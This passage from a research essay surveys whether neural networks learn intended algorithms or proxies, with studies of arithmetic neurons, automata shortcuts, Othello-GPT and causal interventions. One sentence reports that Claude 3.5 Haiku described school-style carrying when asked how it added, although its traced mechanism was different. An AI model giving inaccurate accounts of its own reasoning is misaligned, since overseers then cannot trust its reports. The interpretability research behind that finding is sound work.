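For example, if f takes 1,000 more bits to describe than h but saves 0.01 bits per example, the switch from h to f happens after 100,000 examples. If h and f predict equally well on all familiar inputs, f saves nothing per example, so no amount of familiar data causes a switch.

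Marty and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, but less reliably than its shape. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on shape. Across all the variations they tried, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

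More data could also make the problem worse. In another version of the task, each image carried a small watermark that predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but only for images from the same source. The networks relied on shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks once they had enough examples to memorise them. This can happen only when another rule predicts the labels better than the intended function does, which is impossible in a logic puzzle where the label always equals f(x).

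An important limitation of the theory is that it doesn't explain why one rule is harder to learn than another. Marty and colleagues estimate L(r) by training a network on one feature alone and measuring how quickly it learns, so a "simple" rule is one that networks learn from few examples. The formula predicts when a network will switch between two rules only once we know how hard each is to learn.

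### A function that gradient descent cannot find

Some functions may be so hard to learn that, in practice, a model never switches from the proxy to the intended computation. One candidate is the Möbius function μ(n), which is 1 or −1 when n is squarefree and 0 otherwise. A big enough network could store its value for every number in a finite range, so suitable weights exist. Pozdnyakov proved in April 2026 that a common form of training almost never finds them, or even weights that do slightly better than always predicting 0.

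The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network receives n as d separate values, which are either its remainders on division by d different primes or its d digits in a prime base. Each value is a point on a circle. The remainders on division by 3, for instance, are three evenly spaced points.
- The network is fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. It can have any width and depth, and its starting weights are random draws from a normal distribution.
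- Training reduces the average squared error by gradient descent, with a cap on the size of the gradients and random noise added at each step.
- As d grows, the number of steps, the cap and the precision of the gradients grow no faster than some fixed power of d.

Always answering 0 gives an average squared error of 6/π², or about 0.61. For input in the form of remainders, Pozdnyakov proved that, for any positive constants c and A and all large enough d,

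P(error of the trained network ≤ 0.61 − d⁻ᶜ) < d⁻ᴬ

For digits the bound is even smaller. The proof uses the symmetry of the circles. Rotating the points turns μ into a scrambled version of itself, and this kind of training does equally well on every version. A gradient contains information about the target only through the target's correlation with some other function. Since no function correlates noticeably with more than a tiny share of the scrambled versions, noise hides this information.

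A network could still learn to recognise some squarefree numbers without contradicting the theorem. For those numbers, μ is 1 about as often as it is −1, so 0 remains the best answer under squared error. Lowry-Duda had observed this mix of partial success and failure in transformers. A model trained on μ scored 51.0%, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0 and 50% for answering 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. In a test of 20,000 numbers, it recognised 85% of the zeros but only 38% of the 1s and 20% of the −1s.

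The theorem doesn't cover those transformers, because they learn their own representation of the input, which can break the symmetry, and they train on small random batches. Pozdnyakov says it isn't hard to violate the assumptions in this way, but still expects such models to fail. The theorem also gives no specific value of d above which training must fail, so it can't be used to show that a hundred remainders are too many.

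A score of 51% is a clear sign that something is wrong, but a model's failure to learn a hard function is more likely to go unnoticed when an easy rule agrees with the function on most inputs. For squarefree numbers, one such rule is to check divisibility by a few small squares. Lowry-Duda points out that no known method for recognising squarefree numbers is significantly better than factoring them, and that nobody knows whether a fast one exists. But nobody has proved that gradient descent can't learn this function.

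### Long calculations in a few layers

Many tasks require keeping track of something that changes. The state of a light switch after a hundred instructions to flip it or leave it alone is a simple example. If q is the state and σ the instruction, each step applies the same update:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

The obvious method updates the state once for each of T instructions, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, often far fewer than T. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how such a network can still get the right answer. It defines a shortcut as a solution that gives exactly the right states using a number of layers that grows more slowly than T. A shortcut in this sense isn't a proxy, because its disagreement set is empty.

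Exact shortcuts always exist when the number of possible states is finite. Instead of tracking the state, the network can combine neighbouring instructions. For example, two flips amount to leaving the switch alone. If the network combines the instructions in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it reduces 1,024 instructions to one in ten rounds. Some tasks need fewer layers. The light switch needs only one, in which attention computes the share of instructions that are flips and the MLP determines whether the number of flips is odd. Other tasks, such as tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects, can't be solved for all T by a network with a fixed number of layers and reasonable width, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

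Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 tasks of this kind, using sequences of 100 instructions. On every task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. But on the light-switch task, accuracy fell when flips were more or less common than in training, and the errors occurred on sequences with unusual numbers of flips. This is consistent with the network counting the flips and having learned which counts are odd only for counts that were common in training.

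With 100 instructions, each equally likely to be a flip or not, the number of flips is between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time. A network that learned the right answer only for those counts would look almost perfect on familiar inputs, but it would be using a proxy, because it would have learned only part of the exact shortcut. If 80% of the instructions were flips, nearly every sequence would fall outside that range.

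A model can also combine a partly learned shortcut with a correct one. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track rearrangements and found two methods. Some models combined instructions in groups. Others first checked whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible answers, and then used a similar grouping method to find the answer among the rest. This second step was often less reliable on long sequences. Li, Guo and Andreas could steer models towards either method with a preliminary training task, but found no model that tracked the state one step at a time.

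Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that training can also directly reward a proxy when a model has too few layers. The task was to decide which nodes in a graph (a network of links) have a path between them. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this exactly for paths of up to 3ᴸ links, because each layer can triple the distance covered. An easy proxy is to call two nodes connected if both have many links. This works on many random graphs but fails when the two nodes are in separate, densely linked groups.

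In one analysis of transformers trained to decide whether nodes in a graph are connected, the exact method works only for nodes up to 3ᴸ links apart, where L is the number of layers. Connected nodes farther apart push the network toward the proxy, because only the proxy can reduce the error on them. Graphs with separate parts push it away from the proxy, which wrongly connects those parts. Two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on similar graphs but almost always wrong on two separate chains of ten nodes, although the longest path in such a chain has nine links, which is within reach. Removing training graphs with paths longer than nine links enabled the network to handle the chains.

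The proof requires weights that are never negative and treat all nodes alike, but the remedy also worked in standard transformers. Adding layers alone did not work, which is surprising because three layers should cover paths of up to 27 links, and no path in a 20-node graph has more than 19. This may be partly because the training data had too few long paths. One-layer models, which can cover three links, failed on three-link paths when their training graphs had no paths longer than two links.

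### Larger models and written reasoning

A language model can get around its fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back, because each new token is another pass through all the layers. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state while attending mostly to recent tokens. These models stayed perfectly accurate when the share of flips changed and when the sequences got longer.

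Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, looked inside models of this kind. They trained each model on sequences that each used only some of the possible instructions, then tested it on sequences that mixed all of them, and its accuracy was still perfect. Activation patching showed that the MLPs in the last few layers were mainly responsible for the models' answers. In the final layer, they could match 90% of the neurons they examined to particular states, as one would expect if the model tracked the state. They acknowledge that the accuracy on mixed sequences rules out some shortcuts but not all.

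Those models had the correct intermediate steps in their training data, whereas the models in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) were rewarded only for the right final answer. Their task was to follow a chain of links to its end. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain link by link if enough of the training problems are short. If every problem is long, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

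An experiment with the language model Qwen2.5-3B gave similar results on arithmetic problems in which each quantity depended on others. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the highest level, the model solved 52.9% of new problems at that level. It solved 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% even when the mixture stopped at 10. It would be hard to remove the proxy by adding more problems of difficulty 15, since the weaker model had trained only on those.

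Larger models also depend more on their written steps, and their size does not enable them to do the calculation internally. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, was always right on problems of up to 24 steps when it wrote them out. Without written steps, it and every other capable model tested scored close to chance on problems of four or more steps. When the experimenters corrupted a written step, models repaired the mistake at most 6% of the time.

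Supervising intermediate steps can backfire if the network can't yet compute the answer. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, a 2026 paper on transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, describes a path-finding task in which information travels one link per round. After one round, a network can't determine whether a path of 12 links exists, so it should be right about 50% of the time. Networks trained to answer after every round scored 65–70%, probably by using statistics such as the number of links in the graph. They then failed on longer paths even with more rounds. The long paths in Ye and colleagues' graphs created the same incentive, because training required an answer that the exact method couldn't yet compute.

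Written reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports that it improved performance on comparing and sorting but failed on a harder task, finding the intersection of sets. The written steps can also follow a proxy. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model trained to apply a letter transformation twice still wrote two steps when the problem required only one.

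## Is a large collection of local rules a proxy or an algorithm?

Most of the proxies described so far are single rules, such as comparing the last digits of two numbers. Some networks instead seem to combine thousands of rules. Each rule responds to a limited group of inputs, and none gives the answer by itself. Such a collection is a proxy only if its combined answers are wrong on some inputs.

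Most of the evidence comes from language models released by 2024 and small networks trained on a single task, which had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. These findings are about how networks calculate. They don't show a limit on what AI can do, since AI systems of late 2026 prove new theorems.

### How a language model calculates 226 − 68

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind basic arithmetic in four general-purpose language models. Their main example, Llama 3 8B, represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens and the model produces the answer, 158, as a fifth.

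They first used activation patching to find the components that matter. They ran the model on this prompt while overwriting one component with its activation on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". Let r be the right answer, 158, and r′ the answer to the other prompt, 38. If P and P* are the model's probabilities before and after the patch, the component's effect is

E = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

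The effect is large if the patch makes 38 more likely or 158 less likely. Most MLPs had an effect, but only a few attention heads did. Those heads copy information about the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. Probes could read the answer accurately only at that position and only from layer 16 onwards.

To check that these components were sufficient, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of all the others with averages. They then calculated the faithfulness of the circuit C:

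F(C) = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

Here M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component averaged. The quantity s is the right answer's logit (the score a language model gives a possible next token) divided by the highest logit. F averaged 0.96 across the four operations.

This doesn't mean that the circuit answered 96% of the prompts correctly, because an s just below 1 lowers F only slightly. Whenever s is below 1, some other token has the highest logit and the circuit's answer is wrong. The test also included only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so it gives no evidence about the model's behaviour on D.

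Few of the neurons in these MLPs matter for arithmetic. Keeping about 200 neurons in each later layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, was enough for high faithfulness. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted these neurons' activity against the two numbers in the prompt, many showed simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those results. Other neurons respond to a range of values for one number, to a remainder, to a pattern of digits or to two equal numbers.

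An automated procedure compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that a proposed rule covers, and counted an overlap above 60% as a match. It matched 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to at least one rule. The 60% threshold allows fairly loose matches. The researchers also drew up the list of rules by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that human preconceptions may have shaped it.

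Narrow rules can combine to single out one number. Suppose one neuron raises the logits of all numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 has its logit raised by all three neurons, while 168 has its logit raised by two. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute separately and in no particular order.

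### Removing rules and explaining wrong answers

If the rules produce the answers, removing one kind of rule should mainly reduce accuracy on the prompts it covers. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting all neurons of one type to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts that type covers, and generally fell less on other prompts. They say the drop wasn't larger because some neurons don't respond to all the prompts that their rule covers, and because other types of rule still support the right answer.

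They then chose neurons to remove for each prompt separately, using only the two numbers and the correct result to work out which rules should apply. This hurt accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The rules had accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

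Their account of wrong answers is much less complete. They compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, so a shortage of rules wasn't the problem, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. This is weak evidence because the samples were small and the comparison didn't measure support for competing numbers, which also affects the answer. It also doesn't show which prompts the model will get wrong. A short formula defined D for Charton's models of the greatest common divisor, but nobody has extracted a comparable formula from these thousands of neurons.

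### Separate circuits for separate digits

Other experiments have found more structure in the same kind of model. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models calculate the units, tens and hundreds separately. They identified the neurons whose activity best distinguished the sums in one column, such as 7 + 1 in the units column of 347 + 231. They then ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the units have their own circuit, the answer should change to 573, and in this example it did.

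The table shows how often patching one digit's circuit changed the model's answer to exactly the intended mixture of the two results.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These changes are too specific to be accidental, but the separation between digits is incomplete. Patching the units circuit in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. The intended answer gained 31 of those points, other mixtures of the two results gained 18, and outputs that did not combine the two results gained 30. The circuits were also large, and on average about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of them.

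The main tests used only problems without carries. Adding each column separately always solves these, so the tests can't distinguish complete addition from a proxy that ignores carries. In about 70% of sums of two random three-digit numbers, the units or the tens produce a carry. Baeumel and colleagues report that, in a supplementary experiment, Llama 3 8B used the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

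### A carry rule that looks one column ahead

Carries are a particular problem for models that write one digit at a time, because they write the hundreds digit first. Let T be the sum of the two tens digits and U the sum of the two units digits. The carry into the hundreds is

1 if T ≥ 10, or if T = 9 and U ≥ 10; otherwise 0

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B predict the carry into the hundreds from the sum of the tens digits alone. This is enough unless the sum is exactly 9, when the carry depends on the units and the models have to guess. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9 and the units to 12, so the hundreds digit should be 4, but a model that ignores the units may write 3.

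To test the rule, they wrote five sets of 100 problems with different kinds of carry. Both models had trouble with the hundreds digit in the two sets where T was 9, whether or not the units produced a carry, and did well on the others. Probes also detected little information about the final digit of the result while the models were writing the first digit. Their accuracy was below 24%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

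The overall scores fit the rule less well than the paper suggests. The paper predicts that the first digit will be right 97.4% of the time, but this treats the 19 possible values of T as equally likely. Because 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, T is 9 in about 10% of random problems, and guessing in those cases should give a score of about 95%. Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%, and Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%, depending on whether the prompt included a worked example. Three of the four scores are above 95%, so the models probably had some information about the units. The tests on separate kinds of carry are better evidence for the rule than these overall scores.

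Other small networks have learned to handle carries much more completely. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a transformer on addition and verified both its algorithm and the circuit that implements it, including rare cases. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a study of multiplication, reports that changing a carry inside the network from 5 to 10 in one column produced the digit required by the new carry in 85–95% of cases. That network's training data deliberately included many problems with a large number of carries, which are rare in random data.

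### Clocks and rough estimates

A rule for each column isn't the only way to organise addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three language models represent numbers as positions on several circles at once. For a number a, the representation is a fixed linear combination of a itself and the values

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

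On the circle with T = 10, adding 1 is a turn of 36°. 36 is at the same point as 6 (216°), and 59 is at the same point as 9 (324°). Adding the angles gives 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of 5, so the last digit of 36 + 59 is 5. The circle with T = 100 distinguishes all numbers below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could change 95 to 94 or 96. Using both circles makes the result more reliable.

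In GPT-J, attention heads move the representations of both numbers to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 1% of the neurons were enough for the model to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing those neurons' inputs with values from a trigonometric formula preserved about 75% of the performance obtained with the actual inputs.

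The paper couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles, though the model could do this with the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. GPT-J was also right on only 80.5% of sums of two numbers below 100. An exact version of this method would make no mistakes, so the model must be using an imprecise version or combining it with something else.

This account and the bag of heuristics may describe the same neurons, since both studies examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A neuron whose activity repeats every 10 numbers will look like a rule about last digits, and one whose activity repeats every 100 may look like a rule about a range. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this division in a fine-tuned GPT-2, where MLPs mainly estimated the size of the answer and attention layers mainly dealt with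 remainders.

Anthropic's 2025 tracing of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also found two paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other determines that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, which doesn't match this mechanism.

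A rough estimate and the correct last digit are enough to give an exact answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95, because no other number ending in 5 is that close. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead. A model that used only this method would be wrong exactly when its estimate was too far off, and its errors would usually be multiples of 10. Whether these local rules are an algorithm for addition or a proxy for it depends on whether the estimate is close enough for every pair of numbers.

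The rule for 6 and 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems, when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the publication year of a journal volume. In one citation, replacing it with the rule for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. A narrow rule can therefore be part of a general ability, although that ability may still have exceptions.

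### The same sums in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested how far such reuse goes in three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. They gave each model the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons by their effect on the answer, then took those that ranked highly in all three formats. Keeping only 100 to 500 of these shared neurons per layer in the later MLPs preserved nearly all of the faithfulness for addition and subtraction.

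Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one fixed over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons fixed almost none. They conclude that the failures came mostly from different activity in one shared circuit.

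A simpler possible explanation for the repairs is that copying the neurons' activations copies a finished answer, which would repair the output even if the model had obtained that answer by a different method. The neurons are in layer 16 and later, and probes could read the answer more than half the time from layer 19. The labels were also less stable than the neurons. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats (53.9% for addition and 20.1% for multiplication). Partial agreement was much higher, but a label such as "responds to this range of results" evidently leaves out some of what a neuron does.

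Wording also changes which problems a model gets wrong. On 2,520 multiplication problems, Llama 3 8B was right 75.4% of the time when the problems were written in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words. The correct product is the same in all three formats, so a description of D for this model has to include the format as well as the numbers being multiplied.

### Local rules in Othello-GPT

Othello is a cleaner test because its rules define every legal move exactly. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A player may choose an empty square if, in at least one of eight directions, an unbroken line of the opponent's discs connects it to one of the player's own. The discs in that line then change colour. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on random legal games to predict legal next moves. Its training data contained only lists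 of moves, without the board or the rules.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extended a 2024 analysis of how this network works. Earlier research had found that the network represents the state of the board. Simple probes on its activations from the end of layer four could classify a square as empty, the current player's or the opponent's with over 99% accuracy.

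The 2024 analysis found neurons that respond to the line patterns that make a move legal. Of the 1,036 such patterns, 75.2% had a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detected them with an F1 score above 0.99. F1 combines the share of a detector's responses that are correct with the share of relevant cases it finds, and a perfect detector scores 1. With a threshold of 0.9 and a wider choice of neurons, the share of patterns with a detector rose to 90.6%.

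Both figures understate how much of the game these neurons cover, because they include patterns that can never occur. A corner has three usable directions, and the player's own disc can end the line at any of six distances, which makes 18 patterns. Counting this way for all 64 squares gives exactly 1,036 patterns. But 76 of them are for the four central squares, which are full from the start. The neurons cover about 81% of the remaining 960 patterns at the strict threshold and 98% at the looser one.

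A complete set of these detectors would be an exact test of legality, because a move is legal precisely when at least one of its patterns is present. Each detector checks a small part of the definition, unlike a statistical clue such as surgical ink, which is not part of what makes a lesion cancerous.

But Othello-GPT also uses rules that can be wrong. One rule applies when someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, even if B4 or C4 belongs to the player to move. In those cases the network needs more layers to correct its representation of the board. Some other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves so far. That number predicts which squares are likely to be legal. For example, corners are rarely available early in a game.

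The network's top-ranked move is illegal about 0.01% of the time, so the network computes a proxy for the rules of Othello, though a very accurate one. The 2024 analysis suggests that the errors may occur in rare cases that the local rules handle badly, but it didn't examine the errors.

Singh and colleagues looked for rules automatically by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from the answers to at most four questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. Replacing the well-described neurons with their trees kept the network's accuracy high, while removing those neurons reduced it sharply.

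They also removed the neurons for one line and checked positions where only that line made a move legal. Outside the central area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of these positions, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different line made the same move legal. The tenfold difference supports the proposed rules. But in the other 92.3% of positions, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, which suggests that the network has other ways of recognising that the move is legal. Singh and colleagues also cite separate circuits that track changes in the colour of discs and don't follow simple rules.

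### A correct adder can look like a bag of heuristics

One reply to the 2024 analysis objected that a perfectly good algorithm may look like unrelated local checks when a machine performs all its steps at once. Computer hardware provides an example. A parallel adder calculates every carry simultaneously, without waiting for the columns to its right. In decimal form, number the columns from the right, starting with 0, and let tᵢ be the sum of the two digits in column i. The carry into column i is 1 if and only if there is some column j to its right with

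tⱼ ≥ 10, and tₖ = 9 or more for every column k between j and i

This works because a column with a sum of at least 10 produces a carry by itself, and a column with a sum of 9 passes on any carry it receives. Each output digit is then the last digit of the sum of tᵢ and the carry. Adding two three-digit numbers requires six checks, and adding two n-digit numbers requires n(n + 1)/2. The machine can perform all the checks at the same time, so the number of rounds doesn't increase with the length of the numbers.

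Someone who examined this adder one part at a time would find many parts like the one that responds when the tens digits add up to at least 9 and the units digits to at least 10. No single part performs addition. Removing one would mainly harm the sums that depend on it, and Nikankin and colleagues observed the same pattern when they removed one type of rule. Their result shows that narrow rules produce the answers, but it leaves open whether those rules together form an algorithm.

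The important differences are whether the checks are accurate and whether any are missing. The adder's checks are always right and together cover every case. Some neurons in Llama 3 8B failed to respond to prompts that their rule covered, and the model gives some wrong answers. The one-column carry rule simply lacks the adder's checks that look more than one column to the right.

We can work out what happens when those longer checks are missing. Suppose an adder looks at most m columns to the right and assumes that there is no carry if all of them add up to 9. It is wrong only when those m columns all add up to 9 and a carry reaches them from farther right. For long random numbers, a carry arrives about half the time, so the chance of an error in a given digit is about

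½ × 10⁻ᵐ

This is 5% for one column, 0.5% for two and 0.05% for three. Each extra column makes D about ten times smaller, but D is empty only if the adder can look across the whole number. A proxy and an exact algorithm can therefore share nearly all their parts.

### Can a short description generate all the rules?

The same reply proposed using uniformity, an idea from the theory of computation, to recognise an algorithm in a collection of local checks. A logic circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations that accepts inputs of only one size. Adding numbers of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. Computer scientists call the family uniform if a single program can write out the circuit for any n. The parallel adder is uniform, because a short program can list all its checks.

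Without this requirement, the circuits in a family may have nothing in common. Each could store the answers for its own input size, and some such families solve problems that no single program can solve. By analogy, a network's local rules would form an algorithm if a short description could generate all of them, but would be closer to a table of separate facts if they could only be listed one by one.

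The formal definition of uniformity can't answer this question for a single trained network, because it applies to infinite families of circuits. Any finite circuit belongs to some uniform family, since a program can store the whole circuit. The test therefore has to measure how much shorter the description that generates the rules is than the full list of them.

A short description isn't sufficient either. The training code, the random seed and the program that generates random Othello games together give a short description of every weight in Othello-GPT, but they would be just as short if the network had learned completely different rules. A useful description has to state the rules directly so that readers can compare them with the intended function.

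The board patterns in Othello-GPT come closest to passing this test. The rule for legal moves fits in one sentence and generates all 960 patterns that can occur. The network has separate detectors for separate squares, but any network that processes the whole board at once must repeat the same check in many places, as a parallel adder does. The rules that use the move number don't follow from the rule for legal moves, and neither does the rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer for B4 and C4. The network would need further rules to correct them.

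For addition, the length of the description depends on which part of Kantamneni and Tegmark's account it covers. The circles require only nine functions for all numbers below 100. The formula for the neurons' inputs has up to 27 adjustable values for each of the 4,587 neurons they fitted it to, or about 124,000 in total. A table of the answers would be shorter, because there are only 10,000 possible sums. A simple pattern in the formula's values might greatly reduce the number needed, but the paper doesn't identify one.

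### What the two readings predict for unfamiliar inputs

If the network has learned one short description that generates all the rules, it should handle cases that were rare in training about as well as common ones. For example, a long diagonal line on the Othello board would be no harder than a short one. If the network has learned each rule separately, its accuracy should depend on how often it saw the relevant case. Charton and Narayanan's Collatz models behaved in the second way, learning the cases roughly in order from most common to rarest.

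Long chains of carries provide a similar test for addition, because they become exponentially rarer in random numbers as they get longer. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) reports a test with at least 500 problems for each chain length. The models had trained on numbers of up to 10 digits and then on their own answers to problems of up to 19 digits. Models that wrote the last digit first stayed nearly perfect on chains of 20 carries, which did not appear in their training data. Those that wrote the first digit first fell to 80% accuracy. The near-perfect result is hard to explain if the models learned a separate rule for each chain length.

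Failure on longer numbers is harder to interpret, because even an exact adder for three-digit numbers has no checks for a fourth digit and would fail on larger numbers without being a proxy for three-digit addition. Rare cases of a size the network can handle are a fairer test. For Othello-GPT, a corner that becomes legal unusually early would be a good case. Rules based on the move number should count against predicting that the corner is legal, while detectors for board patterns should support that prediction.

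Both kinds of mechanism can also exist in one network. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that evidence for heuristics doesn't rule out exact computation in the same model. The paper defines a heuristic by comparing it with the correct rule for the task, regardless of what individual neurons do.

Chess provides evidence that networks can learn more than rules about the current board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network of the chess program Leela without its usual search through possible moves. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Patching the square where that later move would land reduced the network's preference for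 the right first move, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from patching any unrelated square was, on average, less than a third as large in log odds.

Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles because simple patterns probably weren't enough to solve them. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and it may still rely on simple patterns in other positions.

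## Can intervening on a network's internals tell a proxy from the intended computation?

Removing one type of rule from Llama 3 8B lowered its accuracy mainly on the sums that the rule covers, but removing part of a perfect adder would have much the same effect. In a more demanding test, the researcher proposes a complete algorithm for what the network computes at each stage, changes one intermediate value inside the network, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The intended function and a proxy can predict different outputs for such a change even when they agree on every familiar input.

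### A swap that separates two rules

Checking whether a string of parentheses is properly nested is a small example. Let E be 1 if the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses, and 0 otherwise. Let R be 1 if, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones, and 0 otherwise. A string is properly nested exactly when E and R are both 1, so one algorithm for the intended function f computes both values and answers yes if both are 1. The proxy h uses only E. Suppose, as in Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' experiment, that the training data contain no strings on which f and h differ, such as ")(", for which E is 1 and R is 0.

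We can run the algorithm for f on the base input "()" but replace R with its value on a source input, "))(". E stays at 1 and R becomes 0, so the algorithm outputs "no". The proxy doesn't use R, so it still outputs "yes". The table shows this swap and three others.

| Base | Source of R | E (kept) | R (copied) | Algorithm for f | Proxy h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()` | `))(` | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
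| `()` | `((` | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| `((` | `))(` | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| `))(` | `()` | 0 | 1 | no | no |

An interchange intervention performs the same swap in the network. The experimenter runs the network on the base but overwrites the activations that supposedly hold R with those from the source. If the answer for "()" changes to no, the network has behaved like the algorithm for f. The method is attractive for detecting proxies mainly because it uses two familiar strings to create a combination of E and R that otherwise occurs only in the disagreement set.

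Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the general theory. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if two procedures always lead to the same result. One is to intervene on the network and translate its new state into the algorithm's variables. The other is to translate first and make the corresponding change to the algorithm. The translation is the alignment map. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

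IIA = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b, V ← s) = A(b, v ← s)

Here b is the base input, s is the source input, N is the network and A is the algorithm. V ← s means overwriting the chosen activations with their values on s, and v ← s means doing the same to the algorithm's variable.

An IIA of 80% can be worthless as evidence. In the parenthesis example, a swap is informative only if the base is properly nested and R is 0 for the source. If half of the familiar strings are nested and R is 0 for 40% of them, only 20% of random pairs are informative. A network that ignores R would then score 80% against the algorithm for f, so the baseline for IIA is the score obtained without swapping anything.

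### Searching for the right activations

Nobody knows in advance which activations hold R, or whether any do. Trying every group of neurons is slow, and it can also fail when the network does exactly what the algorithm describes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. It computes

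h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer in all four cases.

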